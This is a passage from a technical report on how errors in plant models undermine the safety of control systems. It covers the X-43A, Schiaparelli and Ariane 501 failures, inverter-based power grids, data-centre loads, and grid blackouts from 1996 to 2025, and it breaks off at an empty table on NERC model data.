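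No simulator run violated the safety property, even though the guarantee lapsed for most of the drive on the fast course. Many such mismatches between model and plant probably go unnoticed. Bohrer and colleagues noticed these because they had built software to look for them. They planned to move the filter to a physical robot next.

### The X-43A booster

None of the certified systems discussed here had a formal proof, but the X-43A's stability margin was somewhat like one because it covered a continuous range of errors, not just the conditions of a particular test. The X-43A's booster was required to have a gain margin of at least 6 dB, and engineers predicted 8 dB in roll before the flight. According to their model, the roll loop would stay stable until its gain reached about 2.5 (10^(8/20)) times the nominal value.

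The X-43A was an unpiloted research aircraft for testing an engine at more than five times the speed of sound. To reach that speed, it rode on a modified first stage of the Pegasus, a rocket that had flown before. A B-52 bomber carried both into the air and released them on 2 June 2001. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), weight limits on the B-52 had led the project to choose a lower trajectory than was usual for a Pegasus. Near the speed of sound, the dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air, which determines how much force a fin produces) was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus flight. A fin at the same angle would therefore produce roughly twice the force.

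The motor ignited 5.19 seconds after release, and the rocket began to pitch up at 8 seconds. At about 11.5 seconds it started rolling from side to side 2.5 times a second, in growing swings. The autopilot worked the fins harder and harder to counter the roll. At 13.02 seconds, the rudder actuator reached its current limit and stalled. The rocket slewed sideways by more than 8 degrees, and half a second later the right-hand fin broke off. Range controllers ended the flight at 48.57 seconds.

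The board examined 613 possible faults and confirmed eleven as contributors, mainly in three groups. The model of the fin actuators contained errors in the electronics and mechanics, and underestimated how much the mechanism gave way under load. The aerodynamic model contained incorrectly entered wind-tunnel data and other data that engineers had misread because there was too little of it. It also ignored how heat protection changed the rocket's outer shape. Finally, engineers had not varied the uncertain parameters enough in their analysis. Some of the faulty models came from Pegasus and others were specific to the new booster.

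Correcting the known errors in the model reduced the predicted margin in roll from 8 dB to less than 2 dB, a loss as large as the entire required margin. The corrected model was still stable. The simulation reproduced the real rocket's loss of control only when the investigators combined all the corrections with variations in the uncertain parameters. The X-43A Mishap Investigation Board concluded that no single factor had caused the loss, but it named excessive control gain as the main cause of the growing oscillation.

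Physically, this is the loop with two lags from the previous section. The controller's gain was too high for the actual plant, and as the swings grew, the actuator reached a limit that made the problem worse. The engineers' method was sound and could have produced the correct stability condition from a correct model. The failure came from relying on one margin to absorb many errors that nobody had measured separately, on a flight through denser air than in previous experience.

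### The Schiaparelli lander

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. Its engineers could not rehearse the whole descent on Earth, so they could verify it in advance only with a single simulator assembled from many sub-models. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities. This approach was standard, and NASA used it too. But a physical effect missing from the model is missing from every run.

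When a parachute opens at supersonic speed, its open area swells and shrinks rapidly, and the force on the spacecraft swings with it. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general, states that the simulator omitted these oscillations. The inquiry found that the oscillations alone could explain the violent motion. Simulations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supported this finding. Many runs of its more detailed parachute model produced rotation too fast for Schiaparelli's sensor.

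The parachute opened on 19 October 2016 at about Mach 2.05, inside the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. The lander began to swing, and its rotation rate exceeded the maximum that its inertial measurement unit could register. The unit correctly flagged this. While the flag was up, the navigation software used the maximum as a constant rotation rate, although the lander was swinging back and forth. The software added up this false rotation and calculated that the lander was almost upside down, an error of about 165 degrees.

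The size of the error depended on how long the flag stayed set. The project team believed this was 15 milliseconds, which at a rate of 150 degrees per second would have added an error of little more than 2 degrees. An error of 165 degrees would take about 1.1 seconds to build up. No one had recorded the real duration when the unit was delivered, or tested the unit's behaviour at saturation afterwards.

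The software then followed its rules until the crash. After the heat shield fell away, a radar measured the distance to the ground, and the software multiplied it by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of −3.6 km. A consistency check detected that the radar and inertial measurements disagreed, but it was designed to handle a faulty radar, not a wrong orientation estimate. After five seconds of disagreement, the software accepted the radar readings anyway, because landing without them was impossible.

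Because the software calculated that the lander was below ground, it released the parachute. It then fired the landing engines and switched them off three seconds later, as soon as the rules permitted, because the calculated energy was far below the threshold for shutdown. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the surface at about 150 m/s.

Tolker-Nielsen lists four root causes, which are the parachute model, the handling of sensor saturation, too little analysis of how the design would cope with faults, and the way the project managed subcontractors and accepted hardware. Simulations before launch had shown rotation above 150 degrees per second in one case, but no one followed up with a worst-case analysis. The inquiry judged that the high rates "were to be expected".

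The report adds that a flag of 15 milliseconds would probably have allowed a successful landing, and that nobody would have found the other root causes. Engineers would probably have taken the landing as evidence that the simulator worked, even though the parachute model would have been just as wrong.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Engineers analysed the X-43A and Schiaparelli flights beforehand, but their models were inaccurate. For the first Ariane 5, they did not analyse one critical unit for the flight, and relied largely on its service on Ariane 4.

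The Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement for the flight computer. One was a backup for the other, with identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, both stopped at almost the same time, about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 4 km.

Both units had stopped while running a function that Ariane 5 did not need. Before launch, the software finds the directions of gravity and north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, this alignment continued briefly after lift-off so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the project team kept the function because they were reluctant to change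 software that had worked well.

The alignment software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it to an integer. *Tema TTIT62*, a course page that reproduces part of the inquiry's findings, explains that Ariane 5 had much higher horizontal velocities early in its trajectory than Ariane 4. The value was too large for the conversion and caused an error. The specification required each unit's processor to shut down after any such error. That rule made sense for random hardware faults, where a second unit would normally still work, but here both units ran the same software on the same flight, so both shut down.

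According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, assuming that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. That assumption was wrong for horizontal bias on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the assumption, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

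The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that injecting simulated acceleration signals into a real inertial unit on a turntable would have revealed the failure. The supplier tested the hardware rigorously against the physical environment, but not with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Another facility ran many simulated flights with real equipment in the loop, but simulated both inertial units in software. The board also objected that the unit's specification did not state the operating limits that followed from its design, and argued that stating such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

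A formal proof of the original Ariane 4 software would not have saved Ariane 5. The proof could have assumed that horizontal velocity stays low during the first 40 seconds, which was true for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. Writing the proof could still have helped, because someone would have had to state that assumption explicitly. The actual justification did not appear in the source code, and the board found that the volume of project documents had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers.

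### A driverless car after 300 miles

Some controllers are deployed with little assurance beyond test driving. *Verifying Cyber-Physical Interactions in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) describes a driverless car in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. A defect went undetected through more than 300 miles of testing, then led to a near collision during the competition. It involved an interaction between a limit on the steering rate, meant to protect the steering hardware, and other parts of the control system.

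Driving 300 miles without a failure is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one failure every 100 miles. If failures happen independently with probability p per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is (1 − p)^n, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. This estimate also assumes that the competition resembled the tests. If a particular combination of speed and turn triggers the defect, and the test routes rarely include it, the 300 miles are even weaker evidence of reliability.

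### How many failures are on record?

No documented accident in regular service appears to have been caused by a mismatch between a formally verified controller's plant model and the physical plant. The clearest physical failures come from one laboratory study by Ivanov and colleagues, in which seven verified controllers crashed 29 times in 140 runs. Ariane 501, the X-43A, Schiaparelli and the grid disturbances are not counted here because the controllers involved had been approved without this kind of proof. There is apparently no register of verified controllers or their failures, so there may have been accidents that were never published.

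Few failures have been reported, probably mainly because few verified controllers have been deployed. Bohrer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their method had until then run only on a slow robot that drove in a straight line. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a later summary of the project, again lists one ground robot and the AirSim simulations as tests. Proving safety alone for the richer vehicle model took 279 manual interactions with the prover. In the racing-car study, state-of-the-art verification could handle about 40 of 1,081 LiDAR rays. Researchers have also applied proofs to more serious equipment, such as the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X.

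Poor reporting must also hide some failures, though it is hard to tell how many. The known inquiries concern spectacular losses of publicly funded vehicles that transmitted data almost until they were lost, and even these inquiries are only partly public. The X-43A board marked its detailed findings as export controlled, the Ariane board put further technical detail in a restricted report, and ESA published an abbreviated account of Schiaparelli. A company whose warehouse robot hits a shelf has much less reason to publish anything. If it does, it may call the collision a sensor fault without mentioning that a proof had assumed a perfect sensor. Every crash of the racing car could be described the same way. Near misses are even less visible. In the AirSim experiments, the model's assumptions failed up to 66% of the time without a single safety violation.

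It is also possible that verified controllers really are safer. The VeriPhy robot gives direct evidence on a small scale, since its filter stopped a faulty controller from driving too close to an obstacle. Attempting a proof can also expose design mistakes before anyone builds the system, and the accidents this prevents can't be counted. But the only physical comparison described here between controllers with and without a proof found hardly any difference where the model was accurate. Controllers with a proof were safe in 64 of 70 runs, and those without were safe in 45 of 50. This evidence is also weak, because a controller can be safe even if nobody managed to finish its proof.

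A record of zero accidents would mean more if someone knew how many verified controllers had been running, and for how long. The calculation for the driverless car applies here too. If 20 verified controllers had each run for a year without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 14% a year. With 3,000 controllers, the upper limit would be about 0.1%. The certified cases don't provide a rate for comparison either, because the inquiry reports cover only controllers that failed, not the many that worked.

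## How does inverter-based generation change the grid that controllers were built for?

For most of the last century, large spinning generators mainly determined a power grid's dynamics, and engineers designed its controllers and protective relays for them. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert direct current to alternating current under software control. As these inverter-based resources replace spinning generators, the grid drifts from the model that older controllers rely on, because inverters respond differently to disturbances.

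### Inertia and the speed of a frequency fall

In a coal, gas, nuclear or hydroelectric station, a turbine drives a synchronous generator, whose rotor turns in step with the grid's alternating voltage. When a large station fails, the other generators immediately deliver more electrical power than their turbines supply. The difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy, so the rotors slow down and the grid's frequency falls.

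The inertia constant H is a generator's kinetic energy at normal speed divided by its rated power. With H = 5 s, a generator could deliver its full output for five seconds from its rotation alone. Since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, slowing the rotor by 1% releases about 2% of the energy. This gives the factor 2 in the swing equation,

2H dω/dt = P_m − P_e,

where ω is the speed as a fraction of normal, P_m the mechanical power coming in and P_e the electrical power going out, both as fractions of rated power. If a grid with normal frequency f₀ suddenly loses a share ΔP of its power, the frequency therefore starts to fall at f₀ΔP/(2H). For a 50 Hz grid that loses 5%:

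| | H = 5 s | H = 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of fall | 0.25 Hz/s | 0.625 Hz/s |
| Time to fall 1 Hz without any response | 4 s | 1.6 s |

An ordinary inverter adds to a grid's capacity without adding any kinetic energy. If machines with an inertia constant H of 5 s make up 40% of the running capacity and ordinary inverters make up the rest, the average H is 2 s.

Suppose engineers have proved, on a model with H = 5 s, that a frequency controller keeps the grid above 49 Hz after any loss of up to 5%. Below 49 Hz, relays start to disconnect customers. The controller's reserves begin to respond after 0.5 s and then make up the loss at a steady rate over 5 s. This has the same effect on frequency as the full loss lasting 3 s, so the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz/s × 3 s = 0.75 Hz and stays above the limit. With H = 2 s and the same reserve response, the frequency would fall by 1.875 Hz.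 It passes 49 Hz after about 1.8 s, and customers lose power. The theorem therefore holds only if H is at least 3.75 s. Engineers did not need to state this condition when every power station had a heavy rotor.

Relays that measure the rate of change of frequency have a similar problem. Some small generators disconnect when the frequency changes unusually fast, because this can mean that a fault has cut them off from the main grid. With a threshold of 0.5 Hz/s, they stay connected after a 5% loss of generation if H = 5 s but disconnect if H = 2 s, which removes more power from a grid that is already short of it.

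Low inertia can also make a frequency controller unstable. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a diesel generator whose governor opens the fuel valve as the frequency drops. The governor adds a lag of 0.1 s and the engine adds one of 0.2 s. This is the same loop as dx/dt = −Kx with two lags, where K = 1/(2HR), H is the inertia constant, and R is the droop, the fractional change in frequency that moves the generator from zero to full output. By the Routh criterion, the loop is stable only if K is below 1/0.1 + 1/0.2 = 15. With a typical droop of 5%, K is 10 at H = 1 s, so the loop is stable. If H falls to 0.5 s and the governor stays the same, K rises to 20 and the oscillations grow.

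### Inverters that follow the grid

Most inverters today are grid-following, which means they inject current in step with the voltage at their terminals. Their software finds the right timing with a phase-locked loop (PLL). The PLL keeps a running estimate of the voltage's angle (its position within the cycle), compares it with the real voltage, and speeds the estimate up or slows it down until the two match.

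In a strong grid, the inverter's own current hardly affects the voltage that the PLL measures. In a weak grid, for instance at the end of a long line, it affects the voltage considerably. Let V be the voltage at the far end of the line, X the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current) and I the inverter's current, all as fractions of rated values. If the estimate is an angle θ ahead of the far end, the PLL's error signal is

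e = XI − V sin θ,

and the PLL settles where sin θ = XI/V. Engineers measure the strength of a grid by its short-circuit ratio, which is about 1/X here. At a ratio of 10 and full current, sin θ is 0.1. At a ratio of 1.5 it is 0.67, and if a distant fault reduces V to 0.6, sin θ would have to be 1.11. No such angle exists, so the inverter loses synchronism even though none of its parts has failed.

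The loop can also become unstable when a suitable angle does exist. Reactance is proportional to frequency, so when the PLL speeds up its estimate, XI grows, which increases the error and speeds the estimate up further. Small disturbances die out only if

k_p V cos θ > k_i XI/ω₀,

where k_p and k_i are the gains with which the PLL responds to the error and to the accumulated error, and ω₀ is the grid frequency in radians per second. Take a fast PLL with k_p = 250 and k_i = 35,000 on a 50 Hz grid. At a short-circuit ratio of 10, the left side is 249 and the right side 11. At a ratio of 1.05, they are 76 and 106, so the oscillations grow. Real inverters usually run into trouble at higher ratios than this, because the calculation leaves out their current controllers and filters.

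Neighbouring inverters weaken the grid for each other. If two identical solar farms share a line, both currents flow through X, and XI in the error signal becomes 2XI. If each farm alone has a short-circuit ratio of 3, together they behave as if it were 1.5. When the inverters come from different makers, their PLLs and filters respond at different speeds, and one controller may amplify an oscillation that the other barely damps. In *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids*, Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) write that engineers have reported oscillations in weak grids, with controllers misconfigured at commissioning, and when the network changes after an outage. They add that many cases remain poorly understood and that some begin without a clear trigger.

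To predict such an interaction, an engineer needs a model of every controller involved. According to *Cluster-Based Distributed Small-Signal Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Inverter Networks* (2026), large fleets of inverters are divided among regions, owners and control authorities. Manufacturers may also keep their control diagrams secret. In its 2024 alert *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, asks for detailed models as compiled program files. Planners can run simulations with these files, but a theorem prover needs the equations inside them.

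### Inverters that form the grid

A grid-forming inverter creates its own voltage wave instead of following a measured one, and it lowers its frequency as its output rises. Ajeyemi, Colot and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation*, describe this with the rule ω = −m(p̂ − p_ref). Here ω is the deviation from normal frequency, m the droop, p_ref the scheduled power, and p̂ the measured power p after a smoothing filter with time constant T. Combining the rule with the filter's equation gives

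(T/m) dω/dt = −ω/m + p_ref − p.

This is the swing equation with added damping and with T/m in place of 2H. With a droop m of 5.5% and a filter time constant T of 0.167 s, T/m is 3.03 s, so the inverter behaves like a generator with an inertia constant H of about 1.5 s.

The imitation has limits, because the energy has to come from a battery or another source, and an inverter's transistors can carry little more than their rated current, while a synchronous generator can deliver several times its rated current during a fault. Once a grid-forming inverter reaches its current limit, the equation above no longer describes it, so a proof has to treat current limiting as a separate mode.

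An inverter's inertia depends on software settings, so it can change much faster than a rotor's, which stays the same for decades. If an engineer shortens the filter's time constant from 0.167 s to 0.05 s to get a quicker response, the inertia constant H drops from 1.5 s to 0.45 s. A manufacturer can install the same update on thousands of inverters overnight, so the grid can drift as far in a day as it otherwise would over years of replacing power stations. NERC recommends that owners update their models when firmware or control settings change, and that planners study the effects before the changes are made.

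### Phasor models and electromagnetic transient models

Grid engineers have traditionally used phasor models, which describe each voltage by the size and angle of a clean 50 or 60 Hz sine wave. These models assume that the lines respond instantly, so a computer can advance in steps of several milliseconds and simulate a whole continent's grid. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates instantaneous voltages and currents, often in steps of microseconds, and accounts for the time that inductors and capacitors take to respond.

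Phasor models suited synchronous generators, whose rotors swing over about a second. Inverter controls act on a time scale of about a millisecond, according to Ajeyemi and colleagues. A phasor model cannot represent a voltage spike that lasts one millisecond, a twentieth of a 50 Hz cycle, but such a spike can trip an inverter's protection. NERC considers standard phasor models adequate for modeling an entire interconnected grid, but generally advises against using them for local studies unless the manufacturer has verified them.

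Ajeyemi and colleagues computed the reachable set of a simplified model of the New England grid with 39 buses (connection points), after uncertain load increases of 180–220 MW at one bus and 135–165 MW at another. They compared this set with 30 EMT simulations that used loads from the same ranges. The simulated results stayed mostly inside the set, but the frequency at a grid-following inverter left it for about 0.1 s after the disturbance. That is about six cycles at 60 Hz, long enough for some protection to act. The simplified model omits the fast response of that inverter's PLL and instead uses a weighted average of the frequencies of the generators and grid-forming inverters.

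The simplification makes the computation much faster. The reachable set took 0.1 s to compute and covers every load in the stated ranges, while the 30 EMT runs took 384 s and cover only 30 combinations. EMT models also omit some detail; this one averages over the switching of the inverters' transistors.

### Data centres as a new kind of load

Loads have changed too. When the voltage on an electric heater drops by 20%, its current drops by 20% and its power by 36%, which relieves the grid. The power supplies in a data centre keep their power constant, so at 20% lower voltage they draw 25% more current, which lowers the voltage further. Older loads were also mostly small and independent, so their fluctuations largely cancelled out. A single AI training campus can draw hundreds of megawatts. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026)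 reports that the demand of such a campus can swing within seconds.

Data centres can also disconnect all at once. Their uninterruptible power supplies switch to batteries or generators when the grid voltage sags, and operators set them to act early because the computers are expensive. One fault can cause a sag across a whole region, so many sites may switch together. PJM (2026), a US grid operator, reported that nearly 3.9 GW of data centres moved to their own generators after a routine disturbance in July 2026. Losing this load leaves the grid with too much power, so the frequency rises. In a 20 GW grid with H = 2 s, losing 1 GW of load raises the frequency at an initial 0.625 Hz/s. Some power supplies also count sags and disconnect after several, so two identical sags can have different results. A model that treats the data centre as a constant load omits both the disconnection and the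 counter.

Data centres might also help the grid. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a PSAL Oxford project on learned controllers for flexible electrical devices, reports a demonstration in which reinforcement learning adjusts power limits across processors to support the grid's frequency. According to the project page, learned controllers of this kind lack safety guarantees, which prevents grid operators from adopting them. Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues consider software power limits too slow for a voltage sag, so their controller acts on the site's batteries and power supplies.

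### What has been proved about grid controllers?

Researchers applied formal methods to power systems well before the recent growth of data centres. According to *Beyond Binary Controllability* (2026), reachable sets are used there mainly for verification and for studying transient stability, which is whether generators stay in step after a fault. During a short circuit, nearby generators speed up because they cannot deliver their power. A proof encloses all the angles and speeds the generators could have when relays clear the fault, and shows that each of these states leads back to normal operation. *Review on Set-Theoretic Methods for Safety Verification and Control of Power System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) also lists studies of small local grids, barrier certificates for voltage limits, and ride-through, which means staying connected and supplying power during a brief disturbance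 of voltage or frequency.

The computation needed for such proofs grows quickly with the size of the grid. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains a neural network to supply a stability function for many different grids. It formally verifies the function on small grids and tests it on medium-sized ones. It then argues that these results make a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized grids almost certain, which may be a reasonable extrapolation but is not a proof.

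Four studies from 2026 prove different properties under quite different assumptions:

| Study | Property proved | Inertia | Network | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeyemi and colleagues | Bounds on frequency and power after load changes | H = 2.43–5 s for generators; the equivalent of 1.5–1.8 s for grid-forming inverters | Fixed voltages, small angles, lines without resistance | Constant power, with steps of uncertain size |
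| Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues | Grid-forming inverters settle after small disturbances | No fixed value | Lines without resistance, at a stated loading | No separate load model |
| Kamal and colleagues | A learned controller returns the frequency to normal | H = 1 s for each diesel generator | One generator and one wind turbine at a single frequency | Step in demand |
| Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues | A data centre meets a ride-through rule | None, since the grid voltage is a given curve | Linear approximation of the site's internal network | Recorded power of an AI training job, scaled up |

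All four studies tested their results only in simulation. According to the published parameters, one very large generator in the New England model holds about 80% of the kinetic energy in the spinning machines, so the model does not represent a low-inertia grid even though five of its ten sources are inverter-based.

Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues show how a stability certificate can expire as the grid becomes busier. They study inverters that lower their voltage as their reactive power rises. Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering net energy, and it strongly affects voltage. For two inverters with equal, nominal voltages joined by one line, their condition reduces to

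k ≤ 1/(2b(1/cos θ − 1)),

where k is the voltage droop gain, b is 1/X for the line, and θ is the angle between the two voltages, which grows with the power on the line. With b = 10, the largest certified gain is 3.2 at 10°, 0.57 at 23° and 0.12 at 45°. In their simulation of a line at about 23°, gains of 0.3 were stable, but raising them to 1.1 and 1.0 with the same scheduled power made the system unstable. A certificate calculated for 10° would have approved both of the higher gains. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable. Häberle, He and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Parametric Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Converter Control*, include the fast dynamics of the lines and hope that such certificates will support future grid rules.

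Kamal and colleagues trained a neural network controller that briefly takes extra power from a wind turbine's rotor when the grid frequency drops. During training, they require a quadratic function of the state to decrease at every step, which proves that the simplified model returns to normal. The network also learns to keep the frequency above 59.5 Hz by imitating optimal actions calculated in advance. This limit was tested in simulation but not proved, and some runs of the simplified model fell slightly below it. The team argues that such brief violations usually do no harm because load-shedding relays wait before they trip, which adds an assumption about the relays.

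In EMT simulations of a small grid with two 2 MW diesel generators, a sudden 0.75 MW imbalance lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. If only the diesel generators supply inertia, the frequency initially falls at 5.6 Hz/s, which leaves very little time to act. The proof doesn't cover two features of the tests, which set small controller outputs to zero and, in one case, run two learned controllers on the same grid.

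Wang, Bhatnagar and colleagues start from a draft Texas ride-through rule. During a voltage sag, a data centre must stay connected and keep drawing a minimum amount of power, and within two seconds of the voltage recovering it must return to 90% of its earlier demand. Their program, SolVRT, either constructs a controller that meets the rule or shows that none exists for the given equipment, voltage curve and workload. The rule is hard to meet because the site's power converters have a fixed capacity S, which limits their active power P and reactive power Q to P² + Q² ≤ S². The more capacity they use to hold up the internal voltage, the less power the site can draw from the grid.

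The team simulated a 200 MW site on a 140-bus grid. SolVRT found that no controller could meet the rule with the planned 25 MVA converters. With 40 MVA converters, its controller rode through sags of three depths. A controller from earlier work also met the rule with one tuning weight set to 0.001, but at 0.8 it disconnected the site about a third of a second into the fault.

SolVRT's guarantee still depends on the voltage curve chosen for the proof. The team uses the deepest and longest sag the rule covers, which is the hardest case for staying connected. But the rule requires the site to draw more power in a milder sag, so the deepest sag may not be the hardest case for that requirement. The controller also has little room for error, because it keeps the internal voltage only 0.5% of nominal above the level at which protection trips. If the voltage stays below that level for 0.02 s, which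 is also the time between the controller's decisions, the protection disconnects the site.

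## What have grid disturbances revealed about the models?

Engineers approved the grid controllers in the following cases using compliance tests and simulations, not formal proofs. The blackouts and near misses are still evidence about plant models, because engineers could compare operators' recordings of the grid with their simulations. A proof based on the same models would have had the same errors in its premises.

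### Five disturbances from 1996 to 2021

On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid was carrying large flows of hydroelectric power from the Pacific Northwest to California. Lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Generators at the McNary dam on the Columbia River then tripped, and power began to swing between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the lines to California opened. The grid split into four islands, and about 7.5 million customers lost power.

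Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Northwest's transmission network, later simulated the same sequence with the standard planning model, and the swings died out. As with the X-43A, the engineers could reproduce the failure only after correcting several parts of the model. The model showed many large thermal generators raising their output as the frequency fell, although their operators ran them in modes that blocked this response. It also misrepresented the controls of a direct-current line to California and the behaviour of electric motors among the loads. Neither the failure nor the model's errors involved solar or wind power, so inaccurate grid models predate the widespread use of inverters.

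On 16 August 2016, smoke from the Blue Cut Fire in southern California caused repeated short circuits on transmission lines. Relays cleared each fault within a fraction of a second, and planners expected solar farms to stay connected. But after one fault, the farms cut their output by nearly 1,200 MW, the largest loss of the day.

About 700 MW of that was lost because inverters tripped when their software calculated a frequency below 57 Hz, although the real frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz. A short circuit can shift the voltage wave abruptly, and software that measures frequency over a very short time cannot distinguish such a shift from a slower wave. For example, a backward shift of 20 degrees within one 60 Hz cycle is measured as a drop of 20/360 × 60 = 3.3 Hz, to 56.7 Hz. Most of the remaining loss came from momentary cessation, in which an inverter stops supplying current while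 the voltage is low and resumes later. The planning models included neither behaviour.

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes in South Australia brought down transmission lines and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. The state's wind farms rode through the first dips, as their operators expected. But the models had left out a counter in the turbines' controls that reduced output after a set number of dips. Nine wind farms cut their output by a total of 456 MW within seven seconds. The line from neighbouring Victoria made up the difference until it overloaded and disconnected, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

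The turbines' software limited how many voltage dips they would ride through in a short period. The Australian Energy Market Operator had not known about this limit, and the models it had received did not include it. A test with a single dip would not have exposed the omission, because the turbines' response depended on earlier dips. Once the limit was known, owners could raise it by changing settings, which shows that it had little physical basis.

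The British outage of 9 August 2019 involved several such surprises at once. Lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and relays cleared the fault correctly. The system operator held about 1,000 MW of reserve, enough to replace the largest single source it expected to lose. But the offshore wind farm Hornsea One lost 737 MW, a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas station lost 244 MW, and about 500 MW of small generators disconnected, for a combined loss of nearly 1,500 MW. Little Barford's two gas turbines then shut down as well, bringing the total to almost 1,900 MW. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers.

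Hornsea's voltage controls began to oscillate after the lightning strike, and its owner corrected the software the next day. Relays that react to fast frequency changes or sudden shifts in the voltage wave tripped many of the small generators. The one lightning strike set off all of these losses. The reserve would have been adequate if they had been independent, because several would then hardly ever occur within seconds of one another.

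On 9 May 2021, a short circuit at a gas power station near Odessa, Texas, cut the station's output by 192 MW. Solar farms as far as 200 miles away cut their output by a further 1,112 MW, although planners would have expected little loss beyond the station's own. The causes differed between manufacturers and included overvoltage protection, momentary cessation and phase-locked loops that lost synchronism. Another fault near Odessa in June 2022 led to a loss of about 1,700 MW of solar power, partly at the same farms. Investigators had explained the first event in detail by then, but many owners had not yet changed their equipment.

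### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, found in its final report of March 2026 that many interacting factors had caused voltage control to fail.

In the half hour before the blackout, the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators damped them by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage, since a lightly loaded line produces reactive power. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Its protection reacted to overvoltage on the lower-voltage side, although the transmission side was still within its limits. More generators tripped over the next twenty seconds, bringing the loss to about 2,000 MW. The system collapsed less than half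 a minute after the Granada trip.

Each trip made the next one more likely. Most Spanish solar and wind farms operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced. At a power factor of 0.98, a farm that produces 1,000 MW absorbs 203 Mvar (megavolt-amperes reactive, the unit of reactive power). If its output falls to 600 MW, it absorbs only 122 Mvar, and if it trips, it absorbs none. Either change raises the voltage when it is already too high. Emergency plans for a loss of generation are designed mainly to stop the frequency from falling. They disconnect customers, which reduces the power flowing through the lines and raises the voltage further.

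People disagreed immediately about how far renewable energy was to blame. Critics argued that so much solar power that day had left too few synchronous generators running to control the voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that the grid operator had scheduled too few generators for voltage control, and that some of those scheduled absorbed less reactive power than they should have. The operator blamed the power stations, and their owners blamed the operator's planning. Supporters of renewables pointed out that solar farms' inverters could have helped control the voltage, but Spanish rules required the farms to keep to a fixed power factor.

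These explanations are largely compatible. The amount of solar power mattered because solar plants, which did not control voltage under the rules of the time, displaced generators that did. That is a good reason to change the rules or schedule more voltage control, but weak evidence that a grid with this much solar power must be unstable. Low inertia is a poor explanation. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency, but overvoltage was already disconnecting generators before the frequency collapsed.

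The blackout exposed two weaknesses in plant modelling. A planning study that assumed each scheduled generator would absorb its required share of reactive power overstated the available control. Operators also could not observe everything that affected the voltage. According to ENTSO-E's factual report of October 2025, 208 MW of identified wind and solar generation disconnected from distribution networks in the minute before the Granada trip. During the same minute, the net demand of these networks rose by about another 317 MW. Small rooftop systems may have switched off, or customers may have used more power. Operators measured only net demand, so the investigators could not tell which had happened, and better equations would not have supplied the missing data.

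### How often do grid models match the equipment?

Individual blackouts might be exceptions, so it matters whether the models of ordinary wind and solar farms are accurate. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly reduced their output. The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 MW, about 10,000 MW of it between 2020 and 2024. NERC lists poor models and poor study practices among the contributing causes. Its survey of owners provides the best available figures on how far models differ from the settings of real equipment.

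Owners had to report the settings of their inverters and controllers and submit the corresponding models. NERC asked only for information it thought any owner would have at hand, but so few responded by the original deadline of September 2024 that it extended the deadline to November. Some owners left the whole job to manufacturers or consultants, and several large owners had trouble finding even basic controller settings.

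NERC then compared up to four values of each parameter for 150 inverter-based resources. The owner provided the first two by reporting the setting left in the equipment after commissioning or later work and typing in the value used in the model. NERC read the third directly from the model file the owner submitted. The fourth came from the interconnection-wide model, which planners use to simulate one of North America's large synchronised grids. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the sources agreed, excluding the typed-in model values.

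| Parameter | Reported setting and owner's model file | Owner's model file and interconnection-wide model | Reported setting and interconnection-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
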